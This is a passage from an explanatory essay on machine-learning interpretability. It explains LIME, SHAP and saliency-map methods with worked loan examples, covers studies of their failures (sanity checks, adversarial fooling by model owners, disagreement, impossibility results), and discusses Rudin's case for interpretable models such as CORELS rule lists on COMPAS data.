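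It is less clear whether the law came early enough to influence this research. LIME appeared two months before the EU adopted the GDPR and four months before the workshop where Goodman and Flaxman presented their reading of it. But the European Commission had proposed the regulation in 2012, and negotiators had agreed on the text by the end of 2015, so researchers could have known about it beforehand.

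A stronger objection to the legal explanation is that the 1995 Data Protection Directive already contained a similar right, yet in twenty years it had prompted no comparable interest in explanation. The GDPR did add heavier penalties, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and by 2016 companies had more accurate black-box models that they wanted to keep, so a duty to explain mattered more.

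Public concern about secret models also grew that year. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica alleged that COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, was biased against black people. COMPAS was a black box because its owner kept the formula secret, not because it used deep learning.

The subjects of the new papers are the best evidence against law as the main cause. Aria and colleagues found clusters of articles on landslides, solar power, the strength of concrete and diseases of plant leaves, where no applicant needs an explanation. Other papers do cover decisions about people, such as loans and job applications, but researchers responding mostly to the GDPR would have concentrated on those. Researchers working on the other subjects presumably wanted to check their models or learn something from them, as the brain researchers had with their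 saliency maps in 1995.

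## How do LIME and SHAP work, and what did tests of them find?

LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for explaining a single prediction of a black box without replacing it. Both give each fact about a case, such as Anna's debts, a score for how much it raised or lowered the model's output. Their general versions need only the model's outputs, so a bank could use them on a neural network, a random forest or a program whose owner keeps the formula secret. People often draw conclusions that these simple-looking scores don't support.

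### LIME: imitating a model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a model may be too complicated to imitate everywhere and still be easy to imitate close to a single case. They named their method "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", where "model-agnostic" means that it works on any model. Suppose a model has decided that a message is about atheism. LIME explains the decision in five steps:

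1. It lists the words in the message.
2. It makes several thousand copies of the message and deletes a random selection of words from each.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the recorded outputs, using no more than a set number of words and counting errors on the closest copies most heavily.

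The user sees each word in the linear model and its weight. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of deleting words. For a row of numbers such as Anna's application, it can add random noise to each number.

In symbols, the explanation of a case *x* is the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*), where *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

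Here *f* is the black box, *z* is an altered copy, and *z*′ records which words the copy still contains. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which in the 2016 version is zero up to the set number of words and infinite beyond it. The weight πₓ(*z*) is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so the program first picks the words with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

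With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one by a large image network took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by applying it to readable classifiers of book and DVD reviews, which they had trained to use at most ten words for any review. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words on average. This is good evidence for simple models, though a black box may be harder to approximate. The researchers also described cases in which LIME must fail. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, greying out patches can't reveal this. LIME's linear model will also be wrong if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, although a poor fit on the altered copies would warn the user.

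LIME resembles TREPAN, which also trains a readable imitation of a black box on the black box's predictions for made-up cases. TREPAN generates applicants across the model's whole range and produces one tree for everybody, while LIME generates variations on Anna and produces a few weights that apply only to cases close to hers. Ribeiro and colleagues cited Craven and Shavlik's paper on TREPAN, but objected that an imitation of the whole model is hard to keep faithful around each case.

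LIME explains one prediction at a time, so a bank with 1,000 refused applicants would need 1,000 explanations, and debt might count heavily in some and hardly at all in others. LIME's developers partly dealt with this problem by adding a program that selects a small set of cases whose explanations together cover the most important features.

### Huskies and wolves

In LIME's best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever it looked like.

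They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and in the other two the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

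| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The fault was also ideal for LIME, because snow fills whole patches of a picture and anyone can see that it isn't part of a wolf. The test shows that LIME can help people find a fault of this kind, but not how often they would find one that nobody had planted.

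### SHAP: sharing out the output

Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, noticed that several existing methods produce explanations of the same form. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) they listed six, including LIME. In each, the explanation is a sum:

*g*(*z*′) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁′ + φ₂*z*₂′ + …

Each *z*′ is 1 if a fact is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is a starting value, and every other φ is the score of one fact. Lundberg and Lee proposed using the Shapley value for these scores, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko had done in 2010, and called the result SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations".

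Suppose a model gives Anna a risk score of 50. It would give 0 if it knew neither that her debts were high nor that she was new in her job, 10 if it knew only about the debts, and 20 if it knew only about the job. Averaging each fact's contribution over both orders gives the Shapley values:

| Order | Contribution of debts | Contribution of time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Debts, then time in job | 10 | 40 |
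| Time in job, then debts | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The attributions are therefore 20 for debts and 30 for time in the job, which add up to 50. Alone, debts add 10 points and a new job adds 20. The other 20 points appear only when both are present, and the method splits them equally between the two. Anna can't tell this from the scores, because a model in which debts always added 20 and a new job always added 30 would get the same explanation. Under that model, fixing one problem would help her less.

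For *M* facts, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other facts, |*S*| is the number of facts in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only those facts are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before fact *i*.

Lundberg and Lee gave a mathematical reason for preferring these scores. They listed three properties that an explanation should have:

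- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the scores add up to the model's actual output.
- **Missingness:** an absent fact gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other facts are, its score does not fall.

They proved, using earlier results from game theory, that only the Shapley value has all three among explanations of this additive form.

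LIME can give different scores for the same model, depending on σ. If it uses all four combinations of Anna's two facts, with the number of facts removed as the squared distance and σ set to 1, the weighted regression gives debts about 25 and time in the job about 35. If σ is very small, the scores approach 30 and 40, the falls in her score when each fact alone is removed. Neither pair adds up to 50, the fall when both are removed. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make a regression like LIME's produce Shapley values, and called this version Kernel SHAP. In their tests, it needed fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy.

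Those weights no longer measure closeness to Anna, because a copy that keeps only one of five facts gets the same weight as a copy that keeps four. SHAP explains a single prediction, but its scores depend on how the model treats people very unlike Anna, which became important in later criticism.

### What does it mean for a fact to be absent?

Most models can't run with a fact missing, so Lundberg and Lee defined the output without it as the output to expect on average, given the remaining facts. This is hard to estimate, so they also allowed a shortcut that treats the facts as independent and replaces each missing one with values from other people. A cruder shortcut replaces it with the average value.

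These choices can change what a decision is blamed on. Suppose half the bank's applicants are under 25 and new in their jobs, and the other half are older and have held their jobs for years. A model outputs 1, for refusal, for everyone under 25, and ignores time in the job. Its average output is 0.5 and its output for Anna is 1, so the explanation of her refusal divides the difference of 0.5 among the features.

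| How the method fills the gap | Score for age | Score for time in job |
|---|---|---|
| With values that fit the known facts | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With values drawn independently | 0.50 | 0 |

When the method fills gaps with values that fit the known facts, knowing that Anna is new in her job reveals that she is young, so time in the job gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. Drawing values independently gives the right answer about the model here, but it means running the model on 24-year-olds who have held a job for years, which none of the bank's applicants have. The independent version is better for Anna, who wants to know whether the bank refused her because of her age. An analyst who wants to know which facts help predict refusals might prefer the first method.

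A SHAP value also depends on the comparison group. In a linear model with independent inputs, it is the input's weight times the difference between the person's value and the group's average. If each late payment adds 5 points of risk and the average applicant has 0.5 late payments, Anna's single late payment scores +2.5. If the bank compares her only with refused applicants, who average two, the same payment scores −5 and seems to count in her favour. Both scores are correct for the group used.

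Integrated Gradients, a related method for neural networks, has the same problem. For each pixel, it averages the slope of the output along a path from a baseline picture to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's values in the two pictures. If the baseline is black, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network recognises an animal by its black patches.

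The theorem doesn't settle any of this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates it with its assumptions, one of which is that someone has already fixed the model's output for every combination of present and absent facts. That choice determines a single set of Shapley values, and a different choice gives a different set. A defender of SHAP can reasonably reply that this is a reason to report the choice, not to abandon the method. A bank that gives Anna her scores without saying whom it compared her with has left out part of the explanation.

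### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do. They drew a map from a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers in stages, starting with the layer nearest the output, and compared the map at each stage with the original. This took 17 stages for a large photograph classifier. They repeated the test on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

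Maps based on plain slopes and maps from Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly did. This method computes slopes backwards through the network, discarding negative values on the way, and produces sharp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, failed in the same way.

With Integrated Gradients, a person could still make out the shape of a bird in the map after several stages of scrambling the model's layers, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were. Much of the bird's shape came from the photograph, because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the photograph and the baseline.

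In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, yet the Guided Backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any trained model. A doctor who saw a tumour outlined on a map might take it as evidence that the network had recognised it, when the method would have drawn the outline anyway.

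The test did not include LIME or SHAP, so it is not evidence that either would fail. Adebayo and colleagues called their work a step towards better evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map of random noise would also pass if it changed with the weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's result varies with the task. If a picture contains one digit on an empty background, a good map of a trained network and a bad map of a random one may both highlight the digit, because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper describes separate networks that learned to name one of two objects in a picture, such as a digit or a shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that decided the label and passed this modified test. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) likewise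 reports that every method it compared passed a full randomisation test on a small network and artificial pictures.

These replies weaken the case against Guided Backpropagation in general, but they don't justify trusting the maps that stayed the same when the large photograph classifier's weights were randomised. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and reports that the maps change greatly when the weights are randomised.

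### Models that hide their bias

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a model's owner can deliberately make its explanations misleading. They imagined a company that must let customers or regulators question its model before using it for decisions on bail or credit. They built models that made decisions about real people purely by race or gender, but LIME and SHAP explanations often made these models look harmless. This worked on three datasets, covering American defendants, crime in American communities and German borrowers. LIME was more vulnerable than SHAP.

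The weakness arises because both methods judge a model partly by its predictions for invented people who don't resemble anyone in the data. Those predictions may not match the ones it makes for real people. Unrealistic applicants had already lowered TREPAN's fidelity, and a dishonest company could also exploit the mismatch to deceive an auditor.

Despite such attacks, the methods can still be useful to a developer checking her own model, since she has no reason to deceive herself. Attempts to make the methods harder to fool include *SHLIME* (2025). A regulator can also use a simpler check, which is to count the model's decisions on real applicants by race. If the model decides purely by race, the refusal rates will differ greatly between races and expose the bias that the explanations hid.

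### When explanations disagree

Even honest users may get different explanations from different methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

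The data scientists cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. They did not expect the scores to match, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. Krishna and colleagues turned the data scientists' criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. If LIME's top two for Anna are debts and time in the job, and SHAP's are debts and late payments, their feature agreement is one half. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists.

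They applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on slopes to models trained on four datasets:

- **Defendants, with seven facts about each.** In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the facts ran in opposite directions for some defendants.
- **Borrowers, with 20 facts about each.** Disagreement was generally stronger than for the defendants.
- **News articles, with words as features.** Rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
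- **Photographs.** LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about patches, with a feature agreement of 0.95. Two of the slope methods, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001, so their rankings were practically unrelated.

These explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the earlier loan example, slopes and deletions ranked debt and time in the job in opposite orders, and both described the model correctly. Anna would be right to worry only if the bank could pick whichever explanation suited it, or if its staff did not know what each method measured.

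Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. The answers suggest that many staff would not know how to choose. When people thought the explanations disagreed, they often justified their choice with reasons unrelated to the case, such as a method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared. In about a third of the responses, people preferred the explanation that fitted their intuition. This habit is risky because it could have hidden the asthma problem in the pneumonia project.

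The paper found that 12 of the 14 people who said they met such disagreements in their work (86 per cent) either resolved them by personal rules of thumb or did not know how to. This is worrying, but the sample is too small to support an estimate for the whole profession.

In response, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often, with a setting that controls how much. It treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other ways of testing a model. Greater agreement would make the signals less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model. A bank that retrains its network this way gets a different network, so the new explanations don't show why the old one refused Anna.

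### An impossibility theorem

People often want an explanation to help them predict what the model would do if something changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing at this.

To see why, suppose a model predicts the risk of default from debt alone, and debt has five equally common levels. Anna owes 15,000. The table gives the risk, in per cent, under two possible models.

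| Debt | 0 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B | 0 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 70 |

Both models put Anna's risk at 60 per cent, and both have an average risk of 50. Debt is the only input, so its SHAP value is her risk minus the average, which is +10 for both models, and nobody could tell from it which model the bank uses. Yet if Anna pays off 5,000, her risk falls to 50 per cent under model A but rises to 70 under model B.

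The theorem covers every method with two properties. Such a method is *complete*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline group. It is also *linear*, which here means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. The theorem then needs two conditions:

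1. The input can vary around the person's value, and the baseline group includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
2. The model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any given way near the person and to bend elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, a model can behave in any way near Anna and still produce any score, because its behaviour far from her can make up the difference. Someone might use the scores to judge whether more debt would raise or lower her risk. If their method is guaranteed to be right at least 80 per cent of the time for models in which the risk rises, it can be guaranteed right at most 20 per cent of the time for models in which it falls, which is no better than tossing a weighted coin. Even when an input's score is zero, the model may respond strongly to it.

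This is a worst-case result about all models in a family, and the methods might do better on the networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. In a very simple family of curves, which does not even meet the second condition, the score had the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tried to infer from the scores whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the input at all. They found the true answers by changing each input by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Plain slopes and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The images were a hard test for LIME because each feature was a single pixel, and LIME normally scores patches.

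The result does not apply to linear models, and plain slopes are reliable for small enough changes. SHAP also still serves its original purpose. The score of +10 for debt correctly measures how far Anna's risk lies above the average, and a bank could use it for that, but treating it as advice is a mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry rules for a clinical trial had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that this inference is not safe.

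Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times to find out. For Anna, that means entering lower debts and reading the new result. Klimasauskas gave this kind of counterfactual explanation in 1991. It takes more runs if several facts can change together, but a bank can easily run a small network a few thousand times.

### Did the explanations help anyone?

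The best early evidence of a benefit is for people who repair models. Ribeiro and colleagues used a classifier that sorted old internet messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing correctly, but partly by relying on irrelevant words. The word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3 per cent of the time. Training it without many such words lowered its accuracy on the messages to 88.6 per cent but raised its accuracy on the web pages to 69.0 per cent.

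Anyone who compared test scores on the messages would have chosen the worse classifier. People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, usually chose the better one after seeing explanations. They did well with both LIME and a cruder method that deleted the most influential words in turn, but better with LIME. In another experiment, online workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. Each round used new workers, who spent an average of 3.6 minutes on it. After three rounds, the retrained classifiers were considerably more accurate on the web pages.

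In this example, people needed only ordinary knowledge to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. Faults in medical or credit models are seldom so obvious. For example, a doctor who saw that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk would need to know how hospitals treat asthma to understand what had gone wrong.

Lundberg and Lee instead tested whether people share out credit the way SHAP does. They told people short stories and asked them to divide the credit for a result. In one, three men answered five, four and no questions correctly, and together earned 5 dollars because of the best score. The Shapley value gives them 3 dollars, 2 dollars and nothing, respectively. In another, a sickness score was 2 for someone with both fever and cough but 5 for someone with only one. The most common answers, from 52 people for the money and 30 for the sickness score, agreed much better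 with SHAP than with the rival methods. This suggests that people find SHAP's way of sharing credit natural. However, they already understood these simple rules, so the test can't show that SHAP helps anyone understand a model they can't read.

Other evidence is mixed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 122 participants seemed to understand a model better with explanations, but the review of DARPA's programme found that explanations improved results only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. Professionals may overestimate how much these tools help them. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists did not understand current interpretability methods well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models.

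People still use LIME and SHAP despite these results. *midr* (2025) describes the free program **shap** as the most widely recognised implementation of SHAP, and both methods are common in the articles that Aria and colleagues counted. Those counts measure popularity with researchers but don't show whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. Rudin concluded from the failures of post-hoc explanation that important decisions should not depend on black boxes.

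## Why did some researchers return to models that are readable by design?

By 2018 researchers knew several ways in which post-hoc explanations could mislead, and many were trying to build better ones. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought this was the wrong response. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued for replacing the black boxes instead. Her argument has four steps:

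1. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box, because the explanation could do its job.
2. If an explanation does not match everywhere, it is wrong about some cases and will mislead people.
3. Readable models are often as accurate as black boxes.
4. People who make high-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models.

Rudin had in mind decisions such as bail and medical treatment. She and her colleagues later gave advertising as an example of a use that probably doesn't need a readable model.

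### Does an inexact explanation have to mislead?

The first step is nearly true by definition for surrogate models. If an extracted tree gave the same answer as the bank's network for every possible applicant, the bank could delete the network. The tree might still be useless as an explanation. Researchers extracting rules in the 1990s found that an exact copy can be far too long to read.

Some explanations are not models at all, so the first step doesn't apply to them. The bank told Anna that she would have got the loan if her debts had been below 11,000. The bank can check this by running the network, and the statement may be exactly true. But the statement couldn't replace the network, because it covers only one applicant.

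For the second step, Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with a black box 90 per cent of the time. Someone who can't tell which 10 per cent of cases it gets wrong has no good reason to trust it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an essay on explaining language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) agree that any approximation must fail somewhere, but they think researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of demanding perfection. Rudin's objection is strongest when nobody knows where the explanation fails. If the bank knew that its extracted tree failed only on very large loans, a clerk could safely use it for small ones.

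An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs but give the wrong reason for them. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both correlated with race. A surrogate could copy most of its predictions using race instead, and a defendant would hear that the model had flagged him for being black. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a program courts use to predict reoffending, of racial bias. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, then inferred that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal record.

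To avoid such confusion, she suggests calling these approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. This weakens her second step, since a summary can be partial without being false. For example, the summary "The network refuses most applicants with high debts" may be true and useful to a regulator, but the same evidence may not support the stronger claim that the network refused a particular applicant because of their debts.

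Rudin also objects that a correct explanation may contain too little information. She shows two saliency maps of one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which pixels matter to the network but not how it uses them. She accepts, though, that explanations can expose some faults. One network that read chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some of the images. She writes that either a readable model or an explanation would have revealed this.

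### Why a good readable model might exist

The argument depends most on its third step, since few people would choose a black box that was no more accurate than a readable model. Rudin makes the claim mainly for data whose individual features are meaningful, such as age or debt. She supports it theoretically with the Rashomon set, the collection of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Breiman borrowed the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters describe the same crimes differently.

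Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as every model *f* for which

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best) + θ

where *L* is the average error on the training data and θ is the extra error the user will tolerate. If the bank's best tree misclassifies 20 per cent of the files and θ is 1 per cent, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models under consideration that belong to the set.

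When many models are nearly as accurate as the best one, at least one of them is likely to be readable. Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, of which 1,000 are nearly as accurate as the best and 526 are simple. If the simple ones are scattered at random, each has a 99 per cent chance of falling outside the accurate group. The chance that all 526 do so is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a per cent. If only 100 of the 100,000 models were accurate, there would have to be more than 5,000 simple ones for the same confidence that at least one was accurate.

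Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not really a random sample. They also prove a version of their result without this assumption. It requires instead that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that a small change to a model has only a small effect on its error. These conditions may hold for loan files, but short rules about single pixels are a very poor approximation of what an image network computes. A Rashomon set of image networks could therefore be very large and contain no readable model.

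Nobody can measure which models will be nearly best on new cases, but the bank can get a rough idea of whether there are many by training just a few standard models, such as a random forest, a neural network and a logistic regression. If they all do about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and searching it for a readable model is worth the effort.

Noise may explain why this happens so often in lending, medicine and criminal justice. Whether Anna repays depends partly on future illness or redundancy, which no application form records. A complex model trained on such data tends to fit chance patterns, so analysts who test on held-back files settle on simpler kinds of models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisier data leads to larger Rashomon ratios through such choices.

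### Three rules against COMPAS

The best-known comparison uses ProPublica's data on people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used 6,907 of these records to predict who would face a new charge within two years. Their program, CORELS, produced lists like this one:

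1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict none.

| | Rule lists | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Size | three or four rules, plus the default | more than 130 questions |
| Information used | age, sex, prior offences | questionnaire answers, combined by a secret formula |
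| Average accuracy on ten test sets | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Standard deviation across test sets | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |

The difference in accuracy is too small to matter. Eight other methods, including random forests and support vector machines, did no better. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports a similar pattern on COMPAS data, with accuracies of 65 per cent for COMPAS, 68 per cent for a logistic regression and 64 per cent for people who learned after each guess whether they were right.

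These results make it hard to justify a secret formula in this case. They are weaker evidence that readable models can match complex ones. COMPAS is not a machine-learned model, and Rudin believes people could read it if its owner published it. The random forest is a fairer test of whether complexity helps, but none of the models predicted this outcome well. About 46 per cent of the people faced a new charge, so always predicting no new charge would have been right 54 per cent of the time.

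The short list has practical advantages that accuracy figures don't measure. If staff mistype 1 per cent of answers, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 questions will contain a mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three questions. A judge can also see which factors the list leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

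The readable rule lists still made unfair predictions. Like COMPAS, they wrongly flagged black people more often than white people. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because the black people in the data were younger on average and had longer records. When the researchers let the program use race, none of its best lists did so. People can still argue that prior offences partly reflect policing, and that is easier to argue when everyone can see the rule.

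Models with similar accuracy can also classify the same person differently. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) compared COMPAS with a count of prior offences alone. COMPAS was only slightly more accurate, yet the two classified 32 per cent of people differently. Rudin sees an advantage in having many good models, because experts can choose the most sensible one. A defendant might reasonably call that choice arbitrary, though a court that buys a black box makes the same choice less visibly.

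### Finding the best short model

Because CART and C4.5 never revise an earlier question, a poor tree may be the fault of the search and not of trees in general. CORELS instead looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of files misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by correcting at least 1 per cent of the files.

Trying every list would take far too long, so the program rules out large groups of lists. Suppose Anna's bank has 1,000 files and the best list so far has three rules and makes 150 mistakes, for a score of 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. Another list begins with two rules that have already misclassified 170 people. The first rule that applies to a person determines the prediction, so later rules can't undo those mistakes. Any list that begins with these two rules must score at least 0.17 + 0.02 = 0.19, so the program discards them all.

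With λ at 0.01, CORELS found the best list for 29,595 records of New York police stops in about a hundredth of a second, then took about 70 seconds to prove that no better list existed. Lowering λ to 0.0025 allowed longer lists and raised the total time to nearly half an hour. The proof covers only the training data and the conditions the researchers supplied, such as age bands.

GOSDT does the same for trees. Rudin and colleagues compare it with CART on the artificial "exactly two of six features" problem that Towell and Shavlik had used. CART's tree had 16 leaves and classified 69.4 per cent of new cases correctly, while GOSDT's had nine leaves and scored 73.2 per cent. The better tree is still poor because trees, unlike M-of-N rules, don't represent counts well, and finding the best model of one kind doesn't help much if that kind doesn't suit the problem.

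A related program, RiskSLIM, builds scoring systems, which doctors have long made by hand. One of its systems predicts arrest after release from prison. A person gains a point for each of four facts, such as being 18 to 24, and loses one for being 40 or over. A total of 1 means a 50 per cent risk of arrest, and a total of 2 means 73 per cent. The program searches directly for whole-number points from −10 to 10 rather than rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression, which often makes the model less accurate.

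A reader can read the whole calculation in each of these models but can't learn from it why a pattern holds, as the pneumonia team found with its asthma rule.

### Sums of curves, built by boosting

Newer additive models, of which the explainable boosting machine is the best known, build each curve from thousands of small decision trees. The program starts with a flat curve for every input. It fits a small tree using only income, adds a fraction of that tree's prediction to the income curve, then fits another small tree to the remaining errors using only debts. It cycles through all the inputs many times. Because each tree uses only one input, all the income trees add up to a single curve, which can change abruptly where the data does. The program can then add grids for a few pairs of inputs, as in the 2015 pneumonia model.

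In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition and asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

A clerk can read every curve and add up Anna's score exactly, but keeping dozens of curves and grids in mind at once is harder. If two inputs usually rise and fall together, such as debts and late payments, the program may also attribute to one an effect that belongs to the other, and the curves won't show this.

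### Networks with a readable layer

For photographs, researchers have mostly made part of a network readable. A prototype network learns to recognise birds by storing small patches from its training pictures, such as the head of one clay-coloured sparrow and the throat of another. In a new photograph, it finds the part most similar to each stored patch and scores the similarity. It then calculates a weighted sum of the scores for each species and picks the species with the highest total. A user sees each stored patch next to the part of the photograph it matched. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues derived them from.

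The patches and the final sum, which determine the network's decision, are readable. But the earlier layers, which turn pixels into the numbers the network compares, remain opaque. A user can see that the network scored two throats as similar, but not whether the score came from the colour, the texture or the lighting.

In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network estimates a list of named concepts, for example bone spurs and a narrowed joint in an X-ray of a knee. A second part predicts the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. If a doctor sees a bone spur that the network missed, she can correct the estimate and get a new prediction. Someone must first label the concepts in the training images, which is expensive.

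If the second part is simple, the doctor can follow how the concepts lead to a diagnosis, but not how the pixels lead to the concepts. The concept names can also mislead. The estimates are usually fractions, and if both parts train together, the network may use a value such as 0.73 for "bone spur" to pass on other information about the picture, in which case the label the doctor reads would no longer describe the number.

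### Is a model readable because its designers intended it to be?

Jacovi and Goldberg object that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". They want models described as readable to be tested for faithfulness in the same way as post-hoc explanations. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside many language models. Some researchers presented these weights as a built-in explanation, but others later cast doubt on that view.

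They also warn against using people's reactions to test explanations. In their invented example, a program highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers. Similarly, a birdwatcher who approves of a prototype network's matches is judging whether they look plausible. A better test would be to alter the colour or lighting of a matched patch and see whether the network's score changes.

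Their objection is weak against a three-rule list, since the rules are the calculation, but much stronger against networks that are only partly readable. Madsen and colleagues cite modular networks, which answer a question by assembling a short program from parts with names like "find" and "filter". Anyone can read the program, but each part is a black box, with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests. Rudin and colleagues make a similar distinction, and for most tables of data they prefer models that people can read completely.

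### What recent benchmarks found

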